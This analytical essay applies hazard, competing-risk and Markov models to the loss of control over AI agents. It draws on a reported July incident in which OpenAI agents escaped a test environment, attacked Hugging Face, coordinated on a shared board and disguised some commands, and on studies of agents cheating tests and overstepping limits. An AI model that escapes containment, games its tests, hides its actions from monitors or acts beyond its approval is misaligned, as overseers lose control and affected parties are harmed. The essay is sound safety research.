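These dates are provisional. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident does not mention the portal, and 18 June falls outside the period that METR examined. Accounts also differ on what kind of portal it was, which would affect how serious the access was but not the intervals. If the dates are right, the affected party depended on OpenAI to notify it and for the final month could not act on what OpenAI already knew. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the victim detected the attack before the company whose agents had carried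 it out.

In a time-dependent risk model, notification is a separate delay from attribution, because a company can know that its agents were responsible without having told the people who need to check their systems. The three dates do not show when OpenAI contained the activity, or whether it was still going on when OpenAI detected it.

### What these records cannot supply

A single sequence gives holding times but hardly constrains a rate. The agents had internet access for about 3.2 days before they obtained data from Hugging Face. If this step has a constant hazard, the equal-tailed 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from 21 hours to 126 days, so the highest and lowest rates compatible with the observation differ by a factor of almost 150.

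Counting each agent separately does not solve this problem, because the 700 agents that joined the attack shared credentials, tools and instructions, so they were not independent trials. Once one agent had found a way to advance, the others could use it. A per-agent rate would count one discovery hundreds of times, and it would not show how quickly a group without a message board would have advanced.

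The record also contains no transition from "spread" to "lost". The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems for up to 46 hours without putting themselves permanently beyond human control. That gives only a lower bound on how long the transition would have taken, and only if the agents were moving towards it. Their aim was to pass a test, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were trying to survive a shutdown.

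Selection bias is another difficulty, because companies write long reports about attempts that succeeded. OpenAI disclosed a failed attempt to reach the internet, which it traced back to 8 May, after a successful attack led it to search its old records. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June, there might have been no public report. The short waits in the table may therefore be typical only of escalations that happened faster than the response.

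The correction for censored cases in the four-state example cannot fix this, because companies seldom publish sequences they stopped early. The published cases also do not show how many similar alerts were harmless. Without that number, we cannot tell whether the decision of 27 June was an unusual mistake or the normal response to a type of alert that is nearly always harmless.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To be useful for estimating rates, a register of such incidents would also have to include episodes that staff stopped within minutes, and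 record when each began, when a person noticed it and why it ended.

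## A model of repeated attempts that end in completion, stopping or escape

An agent that fails at a task can often try again, and each new attempt is another chance to overstep its permissions. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Mohamed Aly Bouke (2026) models this process as ending in completion, stopping or escape, whichever comes first, and measures time in attempts. The preprint also examines the July intrusion, 21 other incidents and 102 safety evaluations to see whether anyone has recorded the data such a model needs.

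An attempt is a unit that the analyst chooses in advance, such as one command or one turn of a conversation. A run is a series of attempts that continues until one of four events ends it.

| Ending | Hazard per attempt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approved completion | $s$ | The agent repairs a program with the tools it was given |
| Safe stopping | $g$ | The agent reports that the task is impossible and does nothing further |
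| Escape | $e$ | The agent uploads a file to a website it was told not to use |
| Termination | $d$ | A monitor shuts the run down |

If none of these happens, the run continues. It also continues when the agent tries to overstep and the environment blocks it. The operator allows at most $K$ attempts, and a run that has not ended by then counts as censored.

Escape here has a much lower threshold than loss of control. Any effect outside the approved scope counts as an escape, whether a forbidden upload or a break-in at another company. In the four-state example, an escape would usually mark the move from the contained state to the foothold state.

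### From a hazard per attempt to a chance per run

Suppose that the four hazards are the same at every attempt. Their sum, $h = s + g + e + d$, is the chance that the run ends at the next attempt. To escape at exactly attempt $t$, the agent must first get through $t-1$ attempts without any ending, which has probability $(1-h)^{t-1}$, and then escape, which has probability $e$. Adding this up over the first $K$ attempts gives a geometric series:

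$$F(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} e\,(1-h)^{t-1} = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right].$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the run has ended by attempt $K$, and $e/h$ is the share of endings that are escapes. That share corresponds to $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$ in the race between escalation and recovery, with attempts in place of days.

For an invented example, let $e = 0.01$ and $g = 0.03$, with $s$ and $d$ both zero, so the agent cannot complete the task within its scope and no monitor will stop it. The long-run chance of escape is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. An impossible task therefore does not make escape certain if the agent sometimes gives up.

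| Attempts allowed | Escaped | Stopped safely | Still running at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6% | 13.8% | 81.5% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 16.3% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 25.1% | 66.5% |
| 50 | 21.8% | 65.3% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 24.6% | 73.7% | 1.7% |

An operator who accepts a 5% chance of escape can allow five attempts. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ below $e/h$, the largest permissible number is

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor,$$

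which here is ln 0.8 / ln 0.96, or 5.47, rounded down. An operator who tolerated 25% would not need a limit at all.

The limit of five attempts depends almost entirely on the escape hazard. If the agent never gave up, its long-run chance of escape would be 100%, but its chance of escaping within five attempts would still be under 5%. Either doubling $g$ to 0.06 or halving $e$ lowers the long-run chance to 14%, but only halving $e$ raises the limit, from five attempts to twelve. The agent is unlikely to give up within a few attempts, so how readily it gives up matters mainly in long runs.

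The probability of escape within a given number of attempts also depends on the size of the hazards, not just their ratio. Bouke compares two agents that are each as likely to escape as to complete their task, with no other endings. If both hazards are 1% per attempt, 9% of runs end in escape within ten attempts. If both are 10%, 45% do, because far more of the runs have ended by then.

### The agent's attempt and the environment's response

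An escape requires the agent to try something outside its scope and the environment to let it through. Bouke writes this as

$$e = a \times b,$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt and $b$ is the chance that such an attempt takes effect.

Two hypothetical companies could both have an escape hazard of 1%. At the first, the agent oversteps on 5% of its attempts and the environment blocks four out of five of these. At the second, the agent oversteps on 1% of its attempts and the environment blocks nothing. Their escape rates are identical at every attempt limit, but only the first company gets warnings. With the earlier safe-stopping hazard of 0.03 and no attempt limit, half of its escapes would follow at least one blocked attempt that a monitor could have noticed. Halving either $a$ or $b$ halves the escape hazard. Training and instructions mainly lower $a$,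 but the second company would gain most from tighter isolation and permissions, which lower $b$.

Without the split, an evaluator can mistake a strong barrier for a well-behaved agent. Bouke discusses a study of reasoning effort that found no unauthorised tool call in 840 runs. The tasks were feasible and the test software blocked the prohibited tools, so $b$ was zero and no violation could have appeared, however often the agents tried. The agents probed the rules more often at the highest effort, but a simple count of violations would not show this.

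Another study that Bouke cites measured both factors for one model, which attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. This suggests that the environment allowed the model to succeed in about half of the runs where it tried, but that is a rate per run rather than per attempt. If each of those runs contained three independent attempts, a $b$ of about 21% per attempt would be enough for half of them to succeed.

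The product is exact as long as $b$ is the chance of success for the attempts the agent actually makes. Its factors do not represent separate causes of risk, because an agent may try more often where it sees an opening, and may choose the attempts most likely to work. In the experiment *The Missing Boundary*, agents broke their limits in 55% of runs when constraints were weakened and an opportunity was present, and in at most 9.33% of runs under the other three combinations of these conditions.

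A similar problem affects evidence about stopping. ImpossibleBench gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so any pass is a form of cheating. When GPT-5 could flag a task for a human, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The natural interpretation is that the option raised $g$, but it may also have made the model less inclined to try cheating. The benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so its results cannot distinguish the two effects.

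### Several agents

A company that runs $N$ agents gives each of them a chance to escape. If the runs are independent, the agents share nothing and one agent's ending does not stop the others, the chance that at least one escapes is

$$1-\left(1-F(K)\right)^N.$$

With five attempts each, ten agents from the example have a 38% chance of at least one escape. Limiting attempts cannot bring this chance within a 5% tolerance, because even one attempt each gives a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

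Agents' escapes may not be independent even if the agents never communicate. For example, ten agents behind one misconfigured firewall may all get through or all fail. Bouke notes that as long as each agent's individual chance of escape stays the same, the chance of at least one escape must lie between $F(K)$ and $N \times F(K)$, or between 4.6% and 46% for the ten agents. The low end is only partly reassuring, because in that case all ten agents escape if any one does.

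When agents communicate, the individual chances change too, so bounds calculated from isolated agents no longer apply. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and some of those that found the shared message board risked their own tasks by running experiments to inform the others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Bouke found improvised communication in other cases too. Seven of the 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents used a channel that nobody had intended for them, such as a dormant public wiki.

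One simplification is to treat ten communicating agents with five attempts each as a single agent with fifty. In the example, this gives 21.8%, compared with 38% for ten isolated agents. The simplification implies that all the agents stop as soon as one stops safely, which did not happen in July. Bouke treats it as a hypothesis to test and proposes comparing groups of agents with and without shared findings, at the same total number of attempts.

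### What 22 incidents and 102 evaluations recorded

Bouke searched for public incidents and multi-step safety evaluations dated between January 2025 and 26 September 2026. Most of the 22 incidents happened during evaluations or internal tests, and only one happened in ordinary deployment. In 13 of them, according to the sources, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking a human. The sources for five others don't mention stopping.

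The remaining four are harder to classify. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An Anthropic research model stopped its attack after realising that the compromised computer was unrelated to its task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used an abort command that failed because of a misconfiguration, then tried to give up seven more times. If a log recorded only completed stops, this agent's estimated $g$ would be zero. In the fourth case, a test of Claude 4 models, the agent contacted regulators and the media, which Bouke counts as overstepping because the operator had not approved it.

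Twenty of the incidents had an effect outside the approved scope, and nineteen involved open internet access from a supposedly isolated environment. Bouke concludes that loss of control often came from persistent agents in permissive environments. The incidents are consistent with this, but they do not show that $b$ is usually high. Because of selection bias in companies' reports, successful attempts would make up most of the record even if environments blocked nearly every attempt. Hardly any of the reports mention blocked attempts, and none gives their number.

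Bouke also judges that in six incidents the agent could not complete its task within its scope. One of the six is doubtful, because the UK AI Security Institute wrote that a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe, incorrectly, that no solution existed. A second reader, who had not seen the first set of answers, agreed on feasibility in 55% of incidents and on stopping in 77%. Nearly all the disagreements on feasibility were about whether a report contained enough information to judge. The count of thirteen agents that continued is therefore more reliable than the count of six infeasible tasks.

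The evaluations could in principle supply hazards, because evaluators control the environment and can log every attempt. Few of them recorded enough.

| Information | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Overstepping, as an outside effect or a broken specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a full outcome | 26 |
| Both as full outcomes | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separate from successful ones | 11, and 12 in part |
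| Running out of attempts separate from failure | 10, and 10 in part |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | 10 |
| Step-by-step records released | 20, and 6 in part |

No evaluation recorded everything the model needs. The study of 840 runs came closest, but it did not include stopping as an outcome.

These gaps limit what anyone can conclude from a published escape rate. Suppose an agent escaped in 8.4% of an evaluation's runs within ten attempts. This rate fits the agent in the example, with an escape hazard of 1% and a stopping hazard of 3%. It also fits an agent that never stops and has an escape hazard of 0.87%. Over 100 attempts, the first agent would escape in 25% of runs and the second in 58%. To distinguish them, the evaluator would have to report how many of the other runs stopped and how many were still going. The evaluations also used 17 different units of attempt, from a tool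 call to a minute of clock time, so a hazard from one can't be directly compared with a hazard from another.

A single auditor extracted the original answers for all 102 evaluations. A second reader checked a sample of 30 and agreed with the auditor on the unit of attempt in only half of them, but on whether the evaluation recorded stopping at all in 87%. A third pass rechecked 50 evaluations against their sources, including all those with step-by-step records. The other 52 still rely on a single reading. Bouke reports that the number of evaluations with both full outcomes could range from 19 to 27, depending on how one resolves the unclear cases, and that none would meet every condition even on the most generous reading.

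That result is fairly reliable, but it partly reflects the audit's design. Bouke chose the questions to fit Bouke's own model, and many of the evaluations were never meant to estimate a hazard. The work is still a preprint, but its data are public, so other researchers can check the classifications.

Researchers have already collected suitable data for less alarming behaviour. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, fitted a competing-risks model to AI answers to mathematics questions, measuring time in tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). An answer could finish correctly, finish incorrectly or reach the token limit. On one problem, the same model gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one run and a wrong answer after 3,032 in another. In a third run, it was still calculating when it reached the limit of 4,096. Counting that run as a wrong answer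 would have confused running out of tokens with being unable to solve the problem.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs of a game in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one at the end. The statistical model allowed a different hazard at each step, but it tracked only one ending and so did not need competing risks. Neither study concerns escape, but both show that evaluators could obtain the missing information by choosing to log it.

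Logs can also be incomplete because agents conceal what they do. METR found that agents in the July incident successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. If agents did conceal actions from those logs, estimates of both $a$ and $e$ would be too low.

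### The ratio of about 47

The July incident supplies one comparison between tasks that agents could and could not solve. OpenAI found that the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test included 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Let $D$ be the number of tasks discussed. The share of never-solved tasks that came up on the board is $0.93D/198$, and the share of solved tasks is $0.07D/700$. The unknown $D$ cancels when one is divided by the other:

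$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

If agents had discussed 100 tasks, 93 would have been among the 198 never-solved tasks (47% of them) and 7 among the 700 solved ones (1%). Because of rounding in the published 93% alone, the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. One line of the preprint has 0.97 instead of 0.07, evidently a misprint, since 0.97 would give a ratio of about 3. The calculation also assumes that both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

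The ratio compares the shares of tasks on which agents overstep, whereas a hazard ratio would compare their chances of overstepping at the next attempt. The two can differ greatly because an agent that solves its task stops making attempts, and so can no longer overstep. Suppose agents have a 1% chance per attempt of turning to the message board, whatever their task. On solvable tasks they also have a 50% chance per attempt of finishing, so about 2% (0.01/0.51) use the board before they finish. On unsolvable tasks they continue for 100 attempts, and about 63% use the board. The ratio of these shares is about 32, although the hazard ratio is 1.

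The real hazard may well have been higher on the never-solved tasks. OpenAI says these tasks were an important reason agents began to probe their environment. But the published figures don't include the number of attempts, so no one can tell how much of the 47 comes from a greater tendency to overstep and how much from longer runs. Some of the 198 tasks may also be solvable, but too hard for the models tested so far.

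### Hazards that change during a run

The attempt limit of five is based on the assumption that later attempts are no more dangerous than the first. OpenAI's account gives a reason to doubt this, because its agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more they tended to turn to methods outside the rules. If the escape hazard in the example tripled after the fifth attempt, the chance of escape within ten attempts would be 15.5% instead of 8.4%, and an evaluation that stopped after five attempts would not show the increase.

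OpenAI also published a chart of the share of agents that joined the message board at seven levels of reasoning effort. By Bouke's reading, almost none joined at the three lowest levels and about 7% joined at the highest. Participation would increase with effort even at a constant hazard, because the agents would have more opportunities to join, so the chart does not settle whether the hazard rises.

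A related debate about how AI agents fail at long tasks shows that it is hard to determine how a hazard changes over time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the hazard falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that the pattern behind this conclusion can arise even if the hazard is constant within every task, because tasks differ in difficulty.

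The same mistake is possible with escape. Suppose that in half of all tasks the environment has a flaw that gives agents a 10% chance of escaping per attempt, and in the other half they cannot escape at all. The average hazard is 5% at the first attempt. By the twenty-first, most of the agents that could escape have done so, and the average among the remaining runs is 1.1%. An analyst who pooled the runs might conclude that agents become safer with time, even though the hazard has not changed within any run.

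Running each task twice would expose the error. Within 20 attempts, 44% of runs escape. If every task carried the same risk, two independent runs would both escape in 19% of cases. In the mixed example they both escape in 39%, because a hole in a task is present in both runs. Zhao uses agreement between runs to study failure on tasks, and compares runs started at different times where possible, since a shared server fault would also make two runs agree. In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose hazard clearly fell. For five leading models in the older of two data sets, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard, but it depended on assumptions that Zhao could not verify from the data, and the results from the newer data set were less consistent.

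The hazards may also depend on the limit. An agent that knows it has five attempts might behave differently on the fifth. If its escape hazard were 5% on the last attempt and 1% on each earlier one, the chance of escape would be 8.0%, and the limit chosen to keep that chance below 5% would have failed. Bouke accepts that an estimate made under one limit may not carry over to another, and proposes testing agents both with and without telling them the limit.

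The preprint nevertheless claims that allowing more attempts never lowers the chance of escape, whatever the hazards. This is true only if the hazards stay the same when the limit changes. For example, an agent might have a 50% chance of completing its task at each attempt, and a 5% chance of escaping only on the attempt it knows is its last. With one attempt, its chance of escape is 5%. With ten, it will almost always finish before the last attempt, so the chance falls to about 0.01%. A strict limit can therefore make escape more likely if the agent is told about it.

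### Attempts, hours and what follows an escape

The number of attempts does not show how much time people have to intervene. The model includes human intervention only through $d$, the chance per attempt that a monitor ends the run, and $d$ depends on how fast the agent works. Suppose a monitor takes an hour on average to stop a run, with a constant hazard. If the agent makes one attempt an hour, $d$ is 63%. The agents attacking Hugging Face on 11 July took about 320 actions an hour. If each action counted as an attempt, $d$ would be 0.3%, about 200 times lower, with the same monitor and staff. An operator who measured $d$ on a slow agent could not use it to set an attempt limit for a fast one.

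The model also ends at the first escape, even if the agent then stops or people regain control. It would record only an escape for the Anthropic research model that broke off its attack, as it would for an agent that went on to take over a network. The chance of escape is only the chance that an episode of lost containment begins. Bouke suggests recording any later detection, recovery or stop separately, and notes that a model with several states could include a return from escape.

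## A Markov model with escalation and recovery

A company can bring an agent back under control and then lose track of it again months later. Unlike Bouke's model, a *Markov model* can represent this, because it lets a process move back and forth between states. Its defining assumption, the *Markov property*, is that the chance of each next move depends only on the present state. If $X_t$ is the state at time $t$, then for any states $i$ and $j$

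$$P(X_{t+s}=j \mid X_t=i \text{ and all earlier states}) = P(X_{t+s}=j \mid X_t=i).$$

In the four-state example, an agent with a foothold therefore has the same prospects regardless of how many footholds it has had before or how long it has held the current one. All results for the example depend on its invented rates.

### The rate matrix

The example's five rates fit into a *rate matrix*, which has a row for each state the process can leave and a column for each state it can enter, both in the order contained, foothold, spread, lost:

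$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} -0.01 & 0.01 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & -0.7 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0 & -0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry off the diagonal is the daily rate of moving from one state to another. Each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state, so every row adds up to zero. The foothold row, for example, has 0.5 for recovery, 0.2 for spread and −0.7 on the diagonal. The last row contains only zeros because nothing leaves an absorbing state.

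The matrix exponential $e^{Qt}$ gives the probability of being in each state at time $t$, from each starting state. Calculating it requires a computer, but simple algebra is enough to find the chance that a foothold ends in loss and the average time to loss.

### From a foothold to loss

As in the event tree for this example, the chance that a foothold leads to lost before the agent returns to contained is

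$$\frac{0.2}{0.7}\times\frac{0.1}{0.4} = \frac{1}{14} \approx 7.1\%.$$

This calculation treats "contained" as a second absorbing state, so the episode ends on recovery. Otherwise the probability of loss would be 100%, because a contained agent would keep gaining new footholds until one ended in loss.

The average time to loss follows from similar reasoning. From any state, it is the average holding time there plus the average time still to go from whichever state comes next. With $m_C$, $m_F$ and $m_S$ for the averages in days,

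$$m_C = 100 + m_F, \qquad m_F = \frac{1}{0.7} + \frac{0.5}{0.7}\,m_C + \frac{0.2}{0.7}\,m_S, \qquad m_S = \frac{1}{0.4} + \frac{0.3}{0.4}\,m_C.$$

The average time to loss of control is 1,430 days from contained, 1,330 from foothold and 1,075 from spread. It is almost three years even when the agent already controls resources in several places, because three times out of four the company recovers and the process starts again.

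Counting footholds gives the same result. One in 14 leads to loss, so the company goes through 14 on average. Each follows about 100 days of containment and leads to an episode of 2.14 days, so the total is 14 × 102.14 ≈ 1,430 days. The agents spend 1,400 of those days contained, 20 in foothold and 10 in spread, so responders have an intrusion to find on only 30 days in almost four years.

In a larger model, an analyst deletes the rows and columns of the absorbing states, changes the sign of the remaining matrix and inverts it. The entries of the inverse are the expected number of days spent in each state, and each row adds up to the average time to loss. In the model here, the first row is 1,400, 20 and 10.

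The average time to loss is a poor guide to when loss will happen. The process spends nearly all its time in the contained state and returns there after each recovery, so the hazard of loss is roughly constant at 1/1,430 per day. This makes the chance of loss within a year about $1-e^{-365/1430}$, or 22%, and the full matrix calculation gives the same result. Half of all losses happen within 990 days.

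### Why faster recovery compounds

Doubling both recovery rates lowers the chance of escalation from 29% to 17% in the foothold state and from 25% to 14% in the spread state, a drop of a little over 40% in each. An agent reaches the lost state only if it escalates before recovery in both states, so the two chances multiply, and the chance that a foothold leads to loss falls by two thirds, to 2.4%.

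| | Original rates | Recovery twice as fast | Escalation twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a foothold leads to loss | 7.1% | 2.4% | 17.8% |
| Average time to loss from contained | 1,430 days | 4,245 days | 574 days |
| Chance of loss within 90 days | 5.9% | 2.1% | 14% |
| Chance of loss within one year | 22% | 8% | 47% |
| Chance of loss within five years | 72% | 35% | 96% |

If recovery were already much faster than escalation, doubling the recovery rate would almost halve the chance of escalation at each stage. This would cut the overall chance nearly fourfold over two stages and nearly 32-fold over five. When the agents speed up, the chance of escalation at each stage rises, and these increases also multiply across stages, as the last column shows.

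Doubling only one of the two recovery rates would lower the chance per foothold to about 4%. Halving the rate of new footholds would leave the chance per foothold at 7.1% and lower the one-year risk to 12%. So in this example, a company that could either halve the rate of new footholds or double both recovery rates should choose faster recovery.

### What the states could be

A working model needs states that people can recognise while the process is in them, and it needs to specify which of those states allow recovery. Foothold and spread are convenient labels, but they are not enough for this. Two published schemes for grading loss of control come close to providing a list of states.

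*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* does limited harm and is easy to contain. Its examples include a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite an instruction to change nothing. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure until people take the systems offline, and recovery is slow. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

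They placed scenarios on this scale by economic damage. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the 130 works they reviewed, and 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage in money. Of those 12, eight were bounded and four were strict. An event that causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment, counts as a deviation, not as loss of control.

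A Markov model has to specify how hard each state is to reverse, a property Stix and colleagues call persistence. But they used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, so we can't tell from their data whether costly events are also hard to reverse. Whether a loss is bounded or strict also depends on whether the AI system is eventually removed. While the system is resisting removal, people may not know which of the two states the process is in.

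*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, grades the evidence instead. It defines seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources. It then assigns one of six warning levels, from 0 to 5, based mainly on where and how often the indicators appear.

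| Category | What places a case there | Can people tell at the time? | Is return possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, easy containment | Usually | Yes, cheaply |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult containment | They can see the harm, but not that it is bounded | Yes, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, permanent harm | Perhaps only once it is too late | No |
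| Levels 0 and 1 | No indicators, or indicators only in research | Yes, if researchers look and publish | Yes |
| Levels 2 and 3 | Isolated or repeated incidents in real use | Yes, if companies disclose them | Yes |
| Level 4 | Widespread incidents, several indicators together, concealment, measurable harm | Partly, because systems hide some behaviour | Uncertain |
| Level 5 | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective correction, harm at scale | Probably, from the harm | Limited options for containment |

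The schema includes a line beyond which systems can't return to a safe state "without destructive measures". If those measures work, the return is still a transition in a Markov model, though its rate might be very low.

Warning levels are easier to observe than degrees of loss, but they describe the evidence about AI systems in general, not the progress of a single escape. Better reporting alone could raise the level. The definitions also contain no time periods, so it is unclear how long a quiet period must last before the level can fall.

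Assigning a level requires considerable judgement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis of this summer's incidents, places the Hugging Face intrusion and two other sets of incidents at Level 2. In one of them, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The analysis identifies three indicators in that case, although the criteria for Level 3 include two indicators in the same system, and those for Level 4 include three in a single case. The schema joins many of its criteria with "and/or", so careful readers could disagree about the level.

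Neither scheme can yet serve as a set of Markov states. Apollo's degrees could describe how an episode ended, and the warning levels could help estimate how often footholds begin. The stages in between are better defined by facts that responders can check in logs, such as whether an agent holds a password nobody gave it.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a Markov chain from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated workplace tasks. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. Fixed rules reduce the 60 possible combinations to five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has read credentials is at the elevated level. If it then makes an irreversible network request, it enters the violated level. This level is absorbing, meaning the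 agent can't leave it, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

The chain counts steps instead of days, so its matrix holds probabilities and each row adds up to one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these probabilities from 2,375 observed steps. A safe agent stayed safe at the next step 54% of the time and moved to mild 32% of the time. To find absorption probabilities, they subtracted the matrix for the non-absorbing levels from the identity matrix and inverted the result. This is the step-based version of the calculation for the four-state example.

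*SafetyDrift* found that every agent would eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. The paper notes that this follows from the chain's design and therefore concentrates on the next few steps. It attributes the certainty to the rule that data exposure and tool use never decrease, but the four-state example allows full recovery and also makes loss certain. Both chains are certain to reach the absorbing state because every other state has a route to it and no route to a different ending. *SafetyDrift* has no state for a finished task, although violations occurred in only 3% of the debugging runs and 4% of the system administration runs. If completion were a second absorbing state, as in Bouke's model, a violation would no longer be certain.

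The classifier detects violations only approximately. It checks which tool an agent uses but not what the agent sends, so it could count a properly anonymised email as a leak. This may partly explain why all 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation.

An observer also can't tell from logs whether an agent is trying to behave as intended. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) handles this with a hidden Markov chain, whose state the observer has to infer. Unlike *SafetyDrift*, which treats every violation as final, this model lets an agent switch back and forth between benign and violating behaviour. It represents irreversible catastrophe as a separate absorbing region.

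Whether a return is possible also depends on the society in which the AI system operates. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that recovery requires systems at every relevant level of society that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild. By this reasoning, the same AI system could be in a recoverable state in a country whose hospitals can run on paper records and in an absorbing state in a country whose hospitals cannot.

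### Whether a lasting vulnerability must end in loss

Stix and colleagues make an argument about society as a whole that involves the same kind of certainty Dhodapkar and Pishori found for agents. They describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which an AI system has, or could acquire by itself, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control once something triggers it. One possible trigger is misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended. Another is a *pure malfunction*, an error that involves no such difference. For example, when asked about one rare string of letters, older GPT models explained the word "distribute".

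Stix and colleagues expect society to reach this state because AI capabilities are growing and because companies and governments gain by giving AI systems wider permissions. After that, society avoids loss of control only if no trigger ever occurs. Even if the alignment problem were solved, a malfunction could still be a trigger, and nobody can show in advance that a system will never malfunction. Every change in a system's capabilities, permissions or surroundings also creates a new risk of a trigger. They conclude that most pathways eventually lead to loss of control.

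They give no probabilities, and a majority of the pathways in a diagram may account for less than half of the probability. The argument is easier to test as a claim about hazards. If the hazard of loss is a constant 1% per year, the chance of loss is about 10% after ten years, 63% after a century and 95% after three centuries, and it approaches 100% over time. This supports their conclusion, though over a much longer period than most policy decisions consider.

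Now suppose the hazard starts at 1% per year but halves every ten years. The total hazard over all future time is finite:

$$\int_0^\infty 0.01 \times 2^{-t/10}\,dt = \frac{0.1}{\ln 2} \approx 0.144, \qquad P(\text{loss ever}) = 1-e^{-0.144} \approx 13\%.$$

The hazard never reaches zero, yet there is an 87% chance that loss never happens. Stix and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that eventual loss can be avoided only if the probability of a trigger is guaranteed to be zero. However, the hazard has to decline fast enough. If it fell to a half of its initial value after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty, and so on, the chance of loss would be 21% after a century and 37% after a millennium, and would still approach certainty over time.

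The argument thus depends on how the hazard changes. Stix and colleagues have good reasons to doubt a steady decline, since new systems bring new failures and economic pressure weakens limits on what the systems may do. For the hazard to keep halving, people would have to learn from failures faster than new systems create them. The July incident gives mixed evidence of such learning. OpenAI introduced faster alert procedures afterwards, but it had earlier rebuilt the compromised server without using what its own responders knew. Ten years without loss of control would do little to distinguish a hazard of 1% per year from one of 0.1%, since the chance of such a period is 90% at the higher hazard and 99% at the lower.

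A vulnerable state might also end without loss if society withdrew the permissions that created it. With a 1% yearly hazard of loss and a 4% yearly chance of leaving the state for good, the race formula gives a 20% chance of loss. But if competition kept pushing society back into the state, repeated exposure would make loss certain again, as in the four-state example.

Stix and colleagues also include bounded loss in their conclusion. An eventual AI accident costing more than $1.4 billion is much more plausible than a permanent loss of control. Even if their argument shows that such an accident is nearly certain, they would need to argue separately that society eventually fails to recover before concluding the same about permanent loss.

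Stix and colleagues first recommend avoiding the state of vulnerability. If society enters it anyway, they propose maintaining continued suspension, in which loss could still happen but safeguards keep preventing it. These safeguards include testing, monitoring, control measures, emergency plans and limits on where companies deploy AI. If they held the yearly hazard at 0.1%, the chance of loss over a century would fall from 63% to about 10%, but it would still approach certainty over a long enough time. Keeping the risk low indefinitely would require safeguards that keep improving. Stix and colleagues add that people may not know whether loss is suspended, or why, and so might drop the safeguard that was preventing it.

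### Missing history and too many states

Suppose that half of all footholds in the example begin when the response team is short-staffed and recovery happens at half the usual rate, and the other half begin when recovery happens at twice the usual rate. The team's speed stays the same throughout an episode. A slow team lets 44% of footholds spread and a fast team lets 17% spread, so 73% of the agents that reach spread are facing a slow team. Agents that reach spread have a 33% chance of going on to lost. A model that ignored how they got there and averaged the two teams equally would give 27%.

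This makes recovery compound less across stages, because whatever let an agent through the first stage may also help it through the second. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and a weekend could slow the response at every stage.

An analyst can restore the Markov property by adding the team's speed to the state. The foothold and spread states would then each split in two, one for a slow team and one for a fast team. The time already spent in a state may also matter, and a semi-Markov model can account for it.

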